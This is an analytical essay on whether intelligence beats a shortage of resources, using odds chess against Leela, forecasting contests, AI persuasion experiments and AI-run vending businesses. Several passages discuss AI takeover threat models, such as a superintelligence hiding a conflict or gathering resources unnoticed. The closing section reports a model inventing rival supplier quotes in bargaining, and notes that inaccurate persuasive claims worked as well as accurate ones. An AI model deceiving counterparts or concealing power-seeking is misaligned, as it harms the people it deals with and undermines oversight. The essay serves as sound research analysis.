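For titotal, the queen games showed the flaw in an argument by the YouTuber Robert Miles. Miles had compared a war between humanity and an advanced AI to a game between an amateur and a grandmaster, and argued that there was no point in discussing the details because the weaker side can't expect to win. But with just an extra queen, an amateur had beaten Stockfish, which is much stronger than any grandmaster. If it were obvious that enough intelligence overcomes any shortage of resources, it would also have been obvious that Stockfish would win without its queen.

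### Programs trained to play from behind

Stockfish was a poor choice for testing what intelligence can do when a queen down. An ordinary chess program looks for the move that does best against the best possible reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses against the best reply, so the program has little basis for choosing the one an amateur would find most confusing. It has also had little practice with such positions.

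Leela's developers had both problems. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), their ordinary networks played much worse as they gave up more pieces, and seemed to treat missing bishops as if they were still on the board. The first remedy was a setting that made Leela assume a weaker opponent. The second, described in Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024), was to retrain the network on games in which Leela started a knight down against a program that imitated strong human players.

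The retrained Leela wins by playing very differently. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that the best moves matter much less in odds chess than creating and keeping up tension, even if this means sacrificing a few more pawns. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs Leela's odds programs on his home computers, adds in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that the side with fewer pieces should avoid even trades, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. The amateur playing Stockfish does the opposite and seeks even trades.

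Two matches played by the chess program Leela come close to a controlled experiment, because its network changed between them while the handicap and the opponents' level hardly did. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in March 2024, Leela used an ordinary network, started a knight down against the grandmaster David Navara, and lost by 7 points to 3. In December 2024, it used a new network, started a knight down against Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, and won by 9.5 to 4.5.

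Leela has since played many of the world's best players. Its match with Joel Benjamin was the first at knight odds with classical time limits, which give each player an hour or more. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five. According to the same discussion, Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost to Leela 8.5 to 0.5 in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes.

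| Opponent | Leela starts without | Time for the human | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navara (March 2024, ordinary network) | A knight | Mostly blitz | 3 out of 10 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman (2024) | A knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15 out of 18 |
| Liang (December 2024) | A knight | Mostly blitz | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Benjamin (January 2025) | A knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5 out of 8 |
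| Caruana (January 2025) | A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 8.5 out of 9 |
| Hikaru Nakamura (2025) | A knight | Blitz | 14 out of 16 |
| Hikaru Nakamura (2025) | A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5 out of 14 |

Leela is weaker without a queen, but still much stronger than Stockfish was in the blogger's games. In late 2024 the Leela Chess Zero project estimated the program's rating at queen odds at between 2,000 and 2,700, depending on how long the human had to think. The blogger's Lichess rating for games of moderate length was 1,600. Even at the bottom of Leela's range, the formula predicts that a player with that rating would score about 9 per cent of the points, whereas the blogger had about 90 per cent of the wins against Stockfish. In games of one minute a side against people rated above 3,000 on Lichess, a level that only very strong players reach, Leela without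 a queen won 338, drew 50 and lost 58.

These results refute the strongest conclusion one could draw from the experiment, that no intelligence can overcome being a queen down. While discussing the experiment, one reader had wondered whether a program designed to exploit human mistakes would do much better at odds chess than Stockfish. This implied a new prediction that developers could test, and it turned out to be right, though at the time it could have looked like an excuse for a disappointing result.

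### Who plays, and for how long

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong post, has the largest collection of results. It uses public Lichess games to graph how often people beat Leela at 14 handicaps, which range from Leela playing without two knights to playing without a queen and both rooks. The graphs separate players by Lichess rating, and most cover blitz games (up to about eight minutes per player) and rapid games (up to 25 minutes).

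The author warns that these figures probably make Leela look stronger than it is. People who start winning tend to stop or move on to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing stay interested. Leela also moves fast, and people tend to copy its speed and play worse than they would against another person. A reader added that people may resign early because the games don't affect their ratings. The author also estimated the rating at which a person would win half the games at each handicap, but thought the estimates were a couple of hundred points too high. The samples are also uneven. One player contributed more than a thousand games at the largest handicap, which produced a spike in the graph.

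Results can also be biased in the other direction. One reader, whose blitz rating was about 2,470, played some 70 games against Leela, which played without its queen, and stopped once his score was above half. Stopping when ahead makes a player look a little better than he is. But the reader was also learning how to beat Leela, and a frozen program can't adapt to its opponent.

A tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025 avoided some of these problems. The players met in person, which ruled out cheating, and earned prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook and each human had 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2,166, which gives it a performance rating of about 2,320. Most of the players were aged 12 to 23 and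 had probably improved faster than their ratings showed, so Leela's result is probably a little better than it looks.

The human winners had to play almost perfectly. Lichess scores how closely a player's moves match a strong program's choices. Nobody who scored below 97 per cent won, and some people lost with scores over 90 per cent.

Leela did much better when its opponents had less time. In blitz, Leela without a rook scored 44.5 points out of 59 against players from the world's top 50, a performance of about 2,910. That is about 600 points above its classical result, a difference nearly as large as the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish. The knight-odds matches fit this pattern. Benjamin, whose rating of 2,473 was well below Caruana's, had an hour per game and won his match, while Caruana had three minutes and got half a point.

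Even at blitz, a superhuman engine can lose to a top player if it gives up enough material. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to beat Leela over a series of games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela took over 86 per cent of the points in the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave the humans an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost on his first day but won the prize with a score of 20 to 14.

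### The price of a piece

Results like these make it possible to measure how much material offsets a difference in strength. The break-even rating is the rating at which a person scores half the points against a program that starts without a particular piece. For classical games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates it at about 2,600 when Leela starts without a knight, 2,400 without a rook and perhaps 2,000 without both knights.

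Leela Chess Zero also offered a simple rule that each point of material is worth roughly 70 rating points. By that rule, playing without a knight would lower Leela's rating by about 210 points, and playing without a queen would lower it by about 630. The rule may help a player choose the next handicap to try, but it can't be right for the first piece. A program rated about 3,550 on equal terms that breaks even with a 2,600 player at knight odds has lost very roughly 950 points by giving up the knight.

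The value of a piece also depends on who receives it. Titotal's write-up of the experiment quotes Kaufman's estimates, from before the new networks, of how much stronger a player must be to give away a knight and still break even.

| Player who receives a knight | Player who can afford to give it | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1,100 | 200 |
| 1,100 | 1,400 | 300 |
| 1,400 | 1,800 | 400 |
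| 1,800 | 2,400 | 600 |
| International master, about 2,400 | About 3,400 | About 1,000 |

Kaufman thought an extra knight is worth only about 50 rating points between average eight-year-olds, because either child may blunder a piece at any moment. This is why titotal could lose as a child to a good player who had no queen, and could beat Stockfish as an adult when it played without a queen.

The last row of the table requires a player stronger than any human, and the difference keeps growing at roughly the rate it had already reached, with no jump at the level of the world champion. If chess had a threshold just above the best human, a player who passed it should be able to give away much more material than the earlier rows suggest. These are one expert's rough estimates, and a threshold in world politics needn't show up in chess. Still, this kind of record could reveal a threshold, because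 it covers ability on both sides of the human limit.

A large enough handicap defeats any player. A lone king can't give checkmate, so no amount of intelligence will win with one. One reader of the LessWrong post, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela without its bishops and knights after about 40 minutes and nine or so attempts. Smaller handicaps are harder to judge, because a loss shows only that this particular program couldn't overcome them. Stockfish's losses without a queen were largely evidence of how its developers had trained it, rather than of what intelligence could do.

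The same caution applies to AI systems outside chess. If a system tried to gain power with few resources and failed, it may have failed because it lacked relevant training. But if a defender could say this after every failure, the explanation would be untestable, like a threshold with no stated level. It is better for the defender to name a handicap in advance. They might predict, for example, that by 2030 a program will break even with grandmasters at queen odds in classical games, and accept a failure as evidence that material matters more than they had thought.

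### From the chessboard to the world

titotal thinks the general point carries over to a conflict with an AI, but the numbers don't. A large enough shortage of resources will always make a task too hard, however clever the player is. A rogue AI that people caught early might face all the world's armies while still relying on humans for power and hardware. A less intelligent AI that people could control might also defeat a more intelligent one if it had far more resources. But nobody knows how large an advantage in such a fight would be equivalent to a queen in chess. It would have to be much more than 30 per cent extra soldiers, since generals have often beaten larger armies. The real world also has secrets, new technology and betrayal, which titotal expects to favour the more intelligent side.

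Readers of the experiment objected mainly to the idea that people would catch the AI early. In chess both players know that the game has begun, but these readers argued that a superintelligence would hide the conflict until it had made sure of winning. Others thought it would start with important resources, because it would have absorbed most of the world's written knowledge and could act much faster than people. Another reader pointed out that strategy games often give the computer extra resources at higher difficulty levels, and human players still beat it. That is a fair example of intelligence overcoming a disadvantage in resources, though the computer opponents in such games are often quite simple.

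The point about concealment is good, but it changes what needs testing. If the AI can build up its forces in secret, the important skill is getting resources without anyone noticing, which no chess result measures. Outside chess, resources can also grow. A trader with a small edge can reinvest the winnings, so a measurement taken at the start may understate the effect of intelligence over several years. On the other hand, people can do things that the rules of chess forbid, such as calling in allies halfway through or cutting off the opponent's electricity.

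The games better support the point about speed. People did far better against Leela when they had more time, even though Leela always played quickly. If this carries over to conflicts with AI systems, people should do much worse in a conflict that ends within hours than in one that lasts for years. Slowing an AI system down or making it wait for approval would then help people as much as having a good deal more material.

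In Kaufman's table, an extra piece is worth a lot to a master and almost nothing to a small child, so the value of humanity's resources depends on how well people would use them against an AI. A sceptic can argue that people have centuries of practice at policing, war and sabotage. A defender can reply that none of it was against this kind of opponent, and that people would use their resources as poorly as an eight-year-old uses an extra piece.

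Odds games could help here if researchers moved them to a setting with secrets, alliances and growth. They could run a business simulation in which an AI system starts with a tenth of a human team's capital, and adjust the fraction until the two sides do equally well. They could repeat this with stronger systems, and with human teams that had and hadn't studied the system beforehand. It would support the defenders if each generation of systems could do as well as the human team with a much smaller fraction than the one before, and the sceptics if the fraction stopped falling while the systems kept improving.

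## Contests in forecasting and persuasion

Forecasting and persuasion have more to do with power than chess does. A ruler who knew which allies would desert him, or who could talk his rivals into giving up, would have a great advantage. Two prominent sceptics have also made a falsifiable prediction about how AI will do at both.

### What the sceptics predicted

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have "simple automated tools". They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

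Their main reason is that they think trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting, where much of the error comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. They think chess is unusual because human limitations matter so much there.

The prediction is falsifiable, because a good human team could lose to an AI system, but "meaningfully" and "simple automated tools" are vague. The prediction gives no number for "meaningfully." The tools need a limit, because a team that could consult its AI opponent could copy its answers and do about as well. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI isn't, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. If the human team may use any AI it likes, hardly any contest could refute them. "Simple automated tools" presumably means something weaker, such as a program that averages the team's forecasts.

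*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later, allows that parts of the framework may eventually need revising, though only beyond the period it tries to foresee. It also argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so the systems couldn't remove them by improving themselves. If humans lost a forecasting contest to AI, that would therefore refute this prediction but not the wider view.

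### Forecasting against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skill clearly makes a difference among people, so forecasting isn't like tic-tac-toe.

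The main comparison between AI and superforecasters is ForecastBench, a continuing benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Epoch AI notes that its questions cover only events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and half from "market" questions, which are taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

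Scoring starts from the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, while a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. ForecastBench converts this score into a Brier Index, on which, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, 50 per cent is as good as always guessing even odds and 100 per cent is perfect foresight.

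In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15 per cent.

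Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better. But Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in a preliminary ranking. The institute thinks these questions may favour AI, because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar things have happened.

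One weakness on the human side of the comparison is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions two years later. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. It cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair, and it matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams.

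The comparison also disadvantages AI in one way. A commenter on the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that it compares a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. Cassi's system combines several models, so in that case both sides benefited from averaging. The crowd median was better than a lone expert, but probably worse than a team whose members talk to each other.

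Good Judgment's other main complaint is that systems may copy the current market price, which they can see on market questions. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that of 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August, 442 did worse than the price they saw, and none reliably beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Two forecasters who both stay close to a good market price will get similar scores whatever their abilities.

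Good Judgment prefers a test by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. The AI only matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. The superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the probability of a cut at 100 per cent, while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but even a forecast of 92 per cent would have had a Brier score of only 0.0064, so a decision like this hardly separates good forecasters from very good ones.

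### Teams of professionals against teams of bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest that fits the prediction better, because fresh teams of people and programs answer the same questions. One team is ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters, known as Pros. The other is the ten programs, or bots, that did best on a separate set of questions. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

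A head-to-head score compares the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave 70 per cent to the actual outcome, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57 per cent.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95 per cent confidence interval |
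|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero |

The Pros won three of the first four seasons by margins that luck could not easily explain, and then the gap almost disappeared. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 the Pros did better on 64 per cent of the 99 questions both teams answered, but that the bots' wins were often by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on the rest, though the samples are too small to support a firm conclusion.

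Individual Pros did better than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot. By summer, only four of the ten did (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). So the best human forecasters may still be a little better than the best single bot, and the bots have reached the top of the human range without clearly exceeding it.

This is the strongest evidence that the forecasting half of the prediction still held at the end of 2026. AI didn't meaningfully outperform trained humans who worked as a team, at least in the sense that Metaculus combined their forecasts. But the questions covered everything from Tesla's deliveries to sport, while Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about geopolitics. A separate score for elections and wars would test the prediction more directly.

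(Some papers claim that AI beat superforecasters earlier, on questions about events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of the evidence, distrusts these claims because information about the outcomes can leak into the systems' research.)

### The first AI win in the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 a bot won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a four-month forecasting tournament open to anyone. Its hundreds of entrants earn points for how accurate their forecasts are and how long they stay accurate. Other bots came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

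The forecaster Robert de Neufville reports in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written while the Cup was still running, that bots held five of the top ten places, including first. But the exact order near the top of such a ranking means little. On Metaculus's individual leaderboard for the spring contest between Pros and bots, the average scores of first and tenth place differed by less than five points per question, while each forecaster's average was uncertain by about six points or more in either direction. If Cup scores are similarly uncertain, the leader could easily have been first by luck.

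The forecasting company Preseen's results also suggest that luck plays a large part. Its bot came third in the spring Cup but finished outside the top five in the summer. Jeffrey Liang built the summer winner alone and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat those of four startups that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million. Either money and staff currently add little to a forecasting bot, or one season is too short to show the difference.

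Three bots in the top five are better evidence than one winner, since all three would have had to be lucky. But according to the Hindustan Times article, the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and many human forecasters already use AI for research. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, says such results are closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests. The Cup shows that AI can compete with good amateurs and some experts, who may have used AI themselves, but it doesn't refute a prediction about trained teams.

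The four-month limit also prevents the Cup from testing Barak and Edelman's argument that intelligence helps less in planning for the distant future. A forecaster at the startup Mantic thinks human judgement still has an advantage in forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to check.

### Persuasion by text

The evidence on persuasion is very different, because AI has clearly exceeded the human range. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the change in ratings with that of a control group that had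 chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 laypeople | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
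| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 6 models | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best, and the most persuasive could win £1,000. The best individual, a coached debater, still had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. The AI's lead over this debater was about three-quarters of the debater's 5.2-point lead over the average layperson. There were too many conversations for luck to explain the AI's lead.

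In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

This evidence seems to count against the sceptics, though it doesn't quite test what they predicted. The human persuaders were trained, but they worked alone and couldn't paste in prepared answers because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. People who change their minds about a policy aren't acting against their own interests. Donors do end up with less money, but most would probably say they wanted to help children, and giving a pound to a good cause is very different from giving away a password or one's savings.

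A closer test would use money that people plainly want to keep. Researchers could give each participant £10 and explain that the persuader will keep whatever the participant hands over. They could then compare an AI system with teams of experienced salespeople who have their own scripts and notes. If the AI got two or three times as much money as the teams, the second half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would have failed.

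Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for the source of the AI's advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also reduced the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

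In Bostrom's terms, this is evidence for speed superintelligence but not for quality superintelligence, because the AI argued about as well as a very good debater but much faster. A defender can reply that nobody would slow an AI down in a real contest, and that speed was always part of the case. That is right at least for written debates. In a spoken debate, people would hear both sides at roughly the same rate, so the AI might lose much of its advantage.

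The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI led by only 1.5 points. When people from the donation experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on what they gave.

Hackenburg and colleagues raise several other points that a sceptic can use. The participants were paid to talk for a median of 14 minutes, which few people would do unpaid with a stranger. The persuaders were strangers, and people may trust a friend or a doctor more than any machine. In mass persuasion, a message's reach often matters more than its persuasiveness. These are reasons to expect less power from a given amount of persuasiveness, so they concern a different part of the return curve from the one the experiments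 measured.

### Three readings of a small margin

AI's margin over people was large in persuasion but about zero in forecasting. A sceptic could say that the forecasting result shows weak returns to intelligence. It might also show that there is little room to improve on human forecasts, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, or just that AI forecasters aren't yet much better than people at the things forecasting requires.

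The scoring rule shows how low headroom would work. Suppose an event has a probability *p*, given the information available, and a forecaster says *f*. The forecaster's average Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term is luck and the second is the forecaster's error. If *p* is 0.8, a perfect forecaster averages 0.16 and one who says 0.7 averages 0.17. Greater intelligence could improve the second forecaster's average score by at most 0.01, so a superintelligence and a decent professional would score almost the same.

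But *p* depends on what forecasters can find out. Suppose better research would divide these events into two groups, four-fifths with a probability of 0.95 and the rest with 0.2. The average probability is still 0.8, but a forecaster who can tell the groups apart scores 0.07 on average instead of 0.16. The headroom looked small only because nobody had done the research. AI might be good at finding this sort of headroom. De Neufville says that a system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, and gives the example of Preseen's bot reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

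On the weak-returns reading, forecasts could be much better, but more intelligence wouldn't improve them much. Perhaps the missing facts are in private conversations, and a forecaster needs contacts to learn them. On the third reading, more intelligence would help, and the bots need more of it.

The trend could help separate these. If the bots had kept gaining on the Pros as fast as they did between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they would have been well ahead by the summer. Instead they stopped at about the human level, as we would expect if headroom were low. But the change between those two seasons was too small to distinguish from noise, and one season is little evidence of a plateau. The Pros may also have had better AI tools by then.

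Some evidence suggests that forecasts could be better than those of the best humans and AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. Better forecasts were presumably possible, though the article also mentions experts who count these failures as one big mistake rather than many separate ones. It also reports that about a year earlier AI had done much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy, than on ordinary ones. Experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, so ordinary contests may not show how much room for improvement there is in forecasting as a whole.

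Researchers could use a game to measure how much headroom there is, at least within that game. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study questions about cause and effect. Researchers can save a game, replay it thousands of times from the same point and count how often each outcome follows. They would then know *p*, the probability of each outcome, and could calculate the best possible average score. If human teams and AI systems both came close to that score, low headroom would explain the small margin between them.

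If both fell well short, the researchers could give the AI more computing power or switch to later models, and check with separate tests that its general ability had risen. If its forecasts then became clearly better than the human teams', the earlier tie would have meant only that AI wasn't yet far enough above people. It would be good evidence for weak returns if the forecasts stayed level even after the AI had far outdone people on the separate tests. Freeciv is simpler than world politics, so the amount of room for improvement wouldn't carry over, but the researchers could repeat the second step with real events.

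A forecaster with even a small advantage in accuracy can make a lot of money by reinvesting the winnings. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million, almost sixteen doublings, in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so it is an extreme case among a great many traders. The amount other people will bet on the other side also limits how much a forecaster can reinvest. FutureSearch, whose bot came fifth in the Cup, began with $100,000 and had made a more ordinary 6 per cent since June.

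## Companies, research and other long tasks

A plan to take over the world would have to keep working for months or years, much longer than a chess game or a persuasive conversation lasts. Barak and Edelman argue that this favours people, because returns to intelligence fall as plans reach further into the future. On their view, an AI engineer would easily outdo a human one, but an AI chief executive would have little advantage, if any.

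### Engineers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term or long-term depending on how soon someone can judge the work. An engineer's goals are short-term because a customer can test a piece of software on the day the engineer delivers it. A chief executive's goals are long-term because nobody can judge a strategy for raising a company's value over ten years until most of the ten years are over. Choosing shares that will do well next week is a short-term goal, however much calculation it takes.

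Planning further ahead demands more skill, so the better analyst's advantage grows at first. But chance and other people's decisions also matter more over longer periods, and beyond some point even the best analyst does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, advises forecasters to skip the questions that a rule of thumb can answer and the ones that nobody can answer, and to work on those in between.

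The argument still allows AI to excel at several of Bostrom's superpowers. Hacking, technology research and making money are work for engineers, scientists and middle managers, who can be brilliant without being in charge. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with social manipulation, since even clever adults struggle to persuade a dog to give up a bone. The experiments in which AI out-argued champion debaters count against this view, at least for text conversations. Barak and Edelman expect the least from AI in strategy, the skill most important for a takeover.

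One reader of the essay objected that scientists and engineers have long-term goals too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew whether it would work. Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. A good software engineer also has to choose a structure that will still suit the program years later. If this is right, most jobs mix short-term and long-term work, and the argument applies to parts of jobs rather than to whole jobs.

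Another reader thought that an AI system needs only one long plan that beats people, while Barak and Edelman have to show that no such plan exists. But the system also has to know beforehand which plan will work, and unpredictability prevents that.

A more serious problem is that a chief executive can do well over ten years without seeing ten years ahead. If two companies start at the same size, and one gains 1 per cent on the other each month through slightly better decisions, it will be 3.3 times as large as its rival after 120 months. The argument limits the gains from long plans, but it doesn't limit the gains that build up over a series of good short ones. Barak and Edelman can answer that people will have AI systems to help them with short-term decisions, so the rival would be making them equally well.

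### Two firms with the same engineers

That answer depends on whom the AI is compared with. An AI system that tried to take control would face people with their own AI tools for tasks such as writing code and securing computers. Barak and Edelman therefore imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and AI advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Both have excellent engineers, so the comparison isolates the value of having AI in charge. Barak and Edelman expect that value to be small.

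They also make the test much more definite by describing how the adviser should work. It can simulate the consequences of a decision and make suggestions, but it has to explain how each one would improve something people can measure, such as revenue. "Sell this product at a loss to gain market share" is acceptable advice. The AI chief executive may follow strategies that have no short explanation, just as a chess program may give up its queen because of an enormous tree of possible replies. Without this rule, if the human chief executive did whatever the adviser recommended, an AI would in effect be running both firms.

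People with AI tools may stop being stronger than the tools alone, as seems to have happened in chess. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could consistently beat a program alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. This doesn't contradict them, because they count winning a chess game as a short-term goal. The two-firm test would show whether chief executives with AI tools still outperform the tools alone.

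A cheaper test can be run in the laboratory. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results, and Barak and Edelman want to know how noise and unpredictability affect it in models of different sizes. If they are right, a large model's lead over a small one should shrink as the environment becomes noisier and the reward comes later.

Whoever runs this test has to separate two effects. Suppose a system gets its reward only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *q* of leading to a dead end. The probability that it ever reaches the reward is

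(1 − *q*)^*H*

With *q* at 1 per cent, the system succeeds in 37 per cent of attempts when the task has 100 steps, but in only about one in 23,000 when it has 1,000, which leaves it almost no successes to learn from. This makes a good long-term planner hard to train, but such a planner could still be useful once trained. Researchers could test this in a small artificial world, where they could calculate the best possible strategy and compare it with what large and small models had learned.

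### Shops run by AI

Trials with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, can measure whether the system can do the task (ability), what its work is worth to other people (output), or whether it gets its way when people resist (control). A decisive strategic advantage is a form of control, but nearly all existing trials measure ability or output.

The start-up Andon Labs lets AI agents run businesses, first in simulation and then in real premises. In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2025) tested whether language models could manage a simulated vending machine. Ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees are all easy tasks, but the models had to keep doing them for millions of words. He presented this partly as a test of the ability to acquire capital, which an AI would need in many dangerous scenarios. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model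 had runs that failed, for instance after it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule. *Vending-Bench* (2026), a set of notes on the benchmark, gives the human result as $844 over 67 days.

The current version lasts a simulated year. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model starts with $500. The averages below come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

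| Model | Average final balance (thousand dollars) | Multiple of the starting money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15.5 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14.4 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.9 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2 | 18 |

In November 2025 the best model had averaged $5,478, so the leading result nearly tripled in ten months. Epoch AI reports an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra made. That suggests the models have a lot of room to improve, but the estimate is a calculation of what the simulation allows, not a record of what people earned in it. The $844 can't serve as that record because it comes from a different version with a shorter run. We therefore can't tell from these numbers whether the models are above or below the human range.

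These earnings also reflect more than intelligence. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5, and *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a similar drop from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and often left its machine mostly empty. Petersson has also said that more ruthless models made more profit in tests, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented rival quotes when it bargained with suppliers. To use this benchmark, a defender of the constant-slope version would need a separate measure of ability and should compare only models that follow the same rules.

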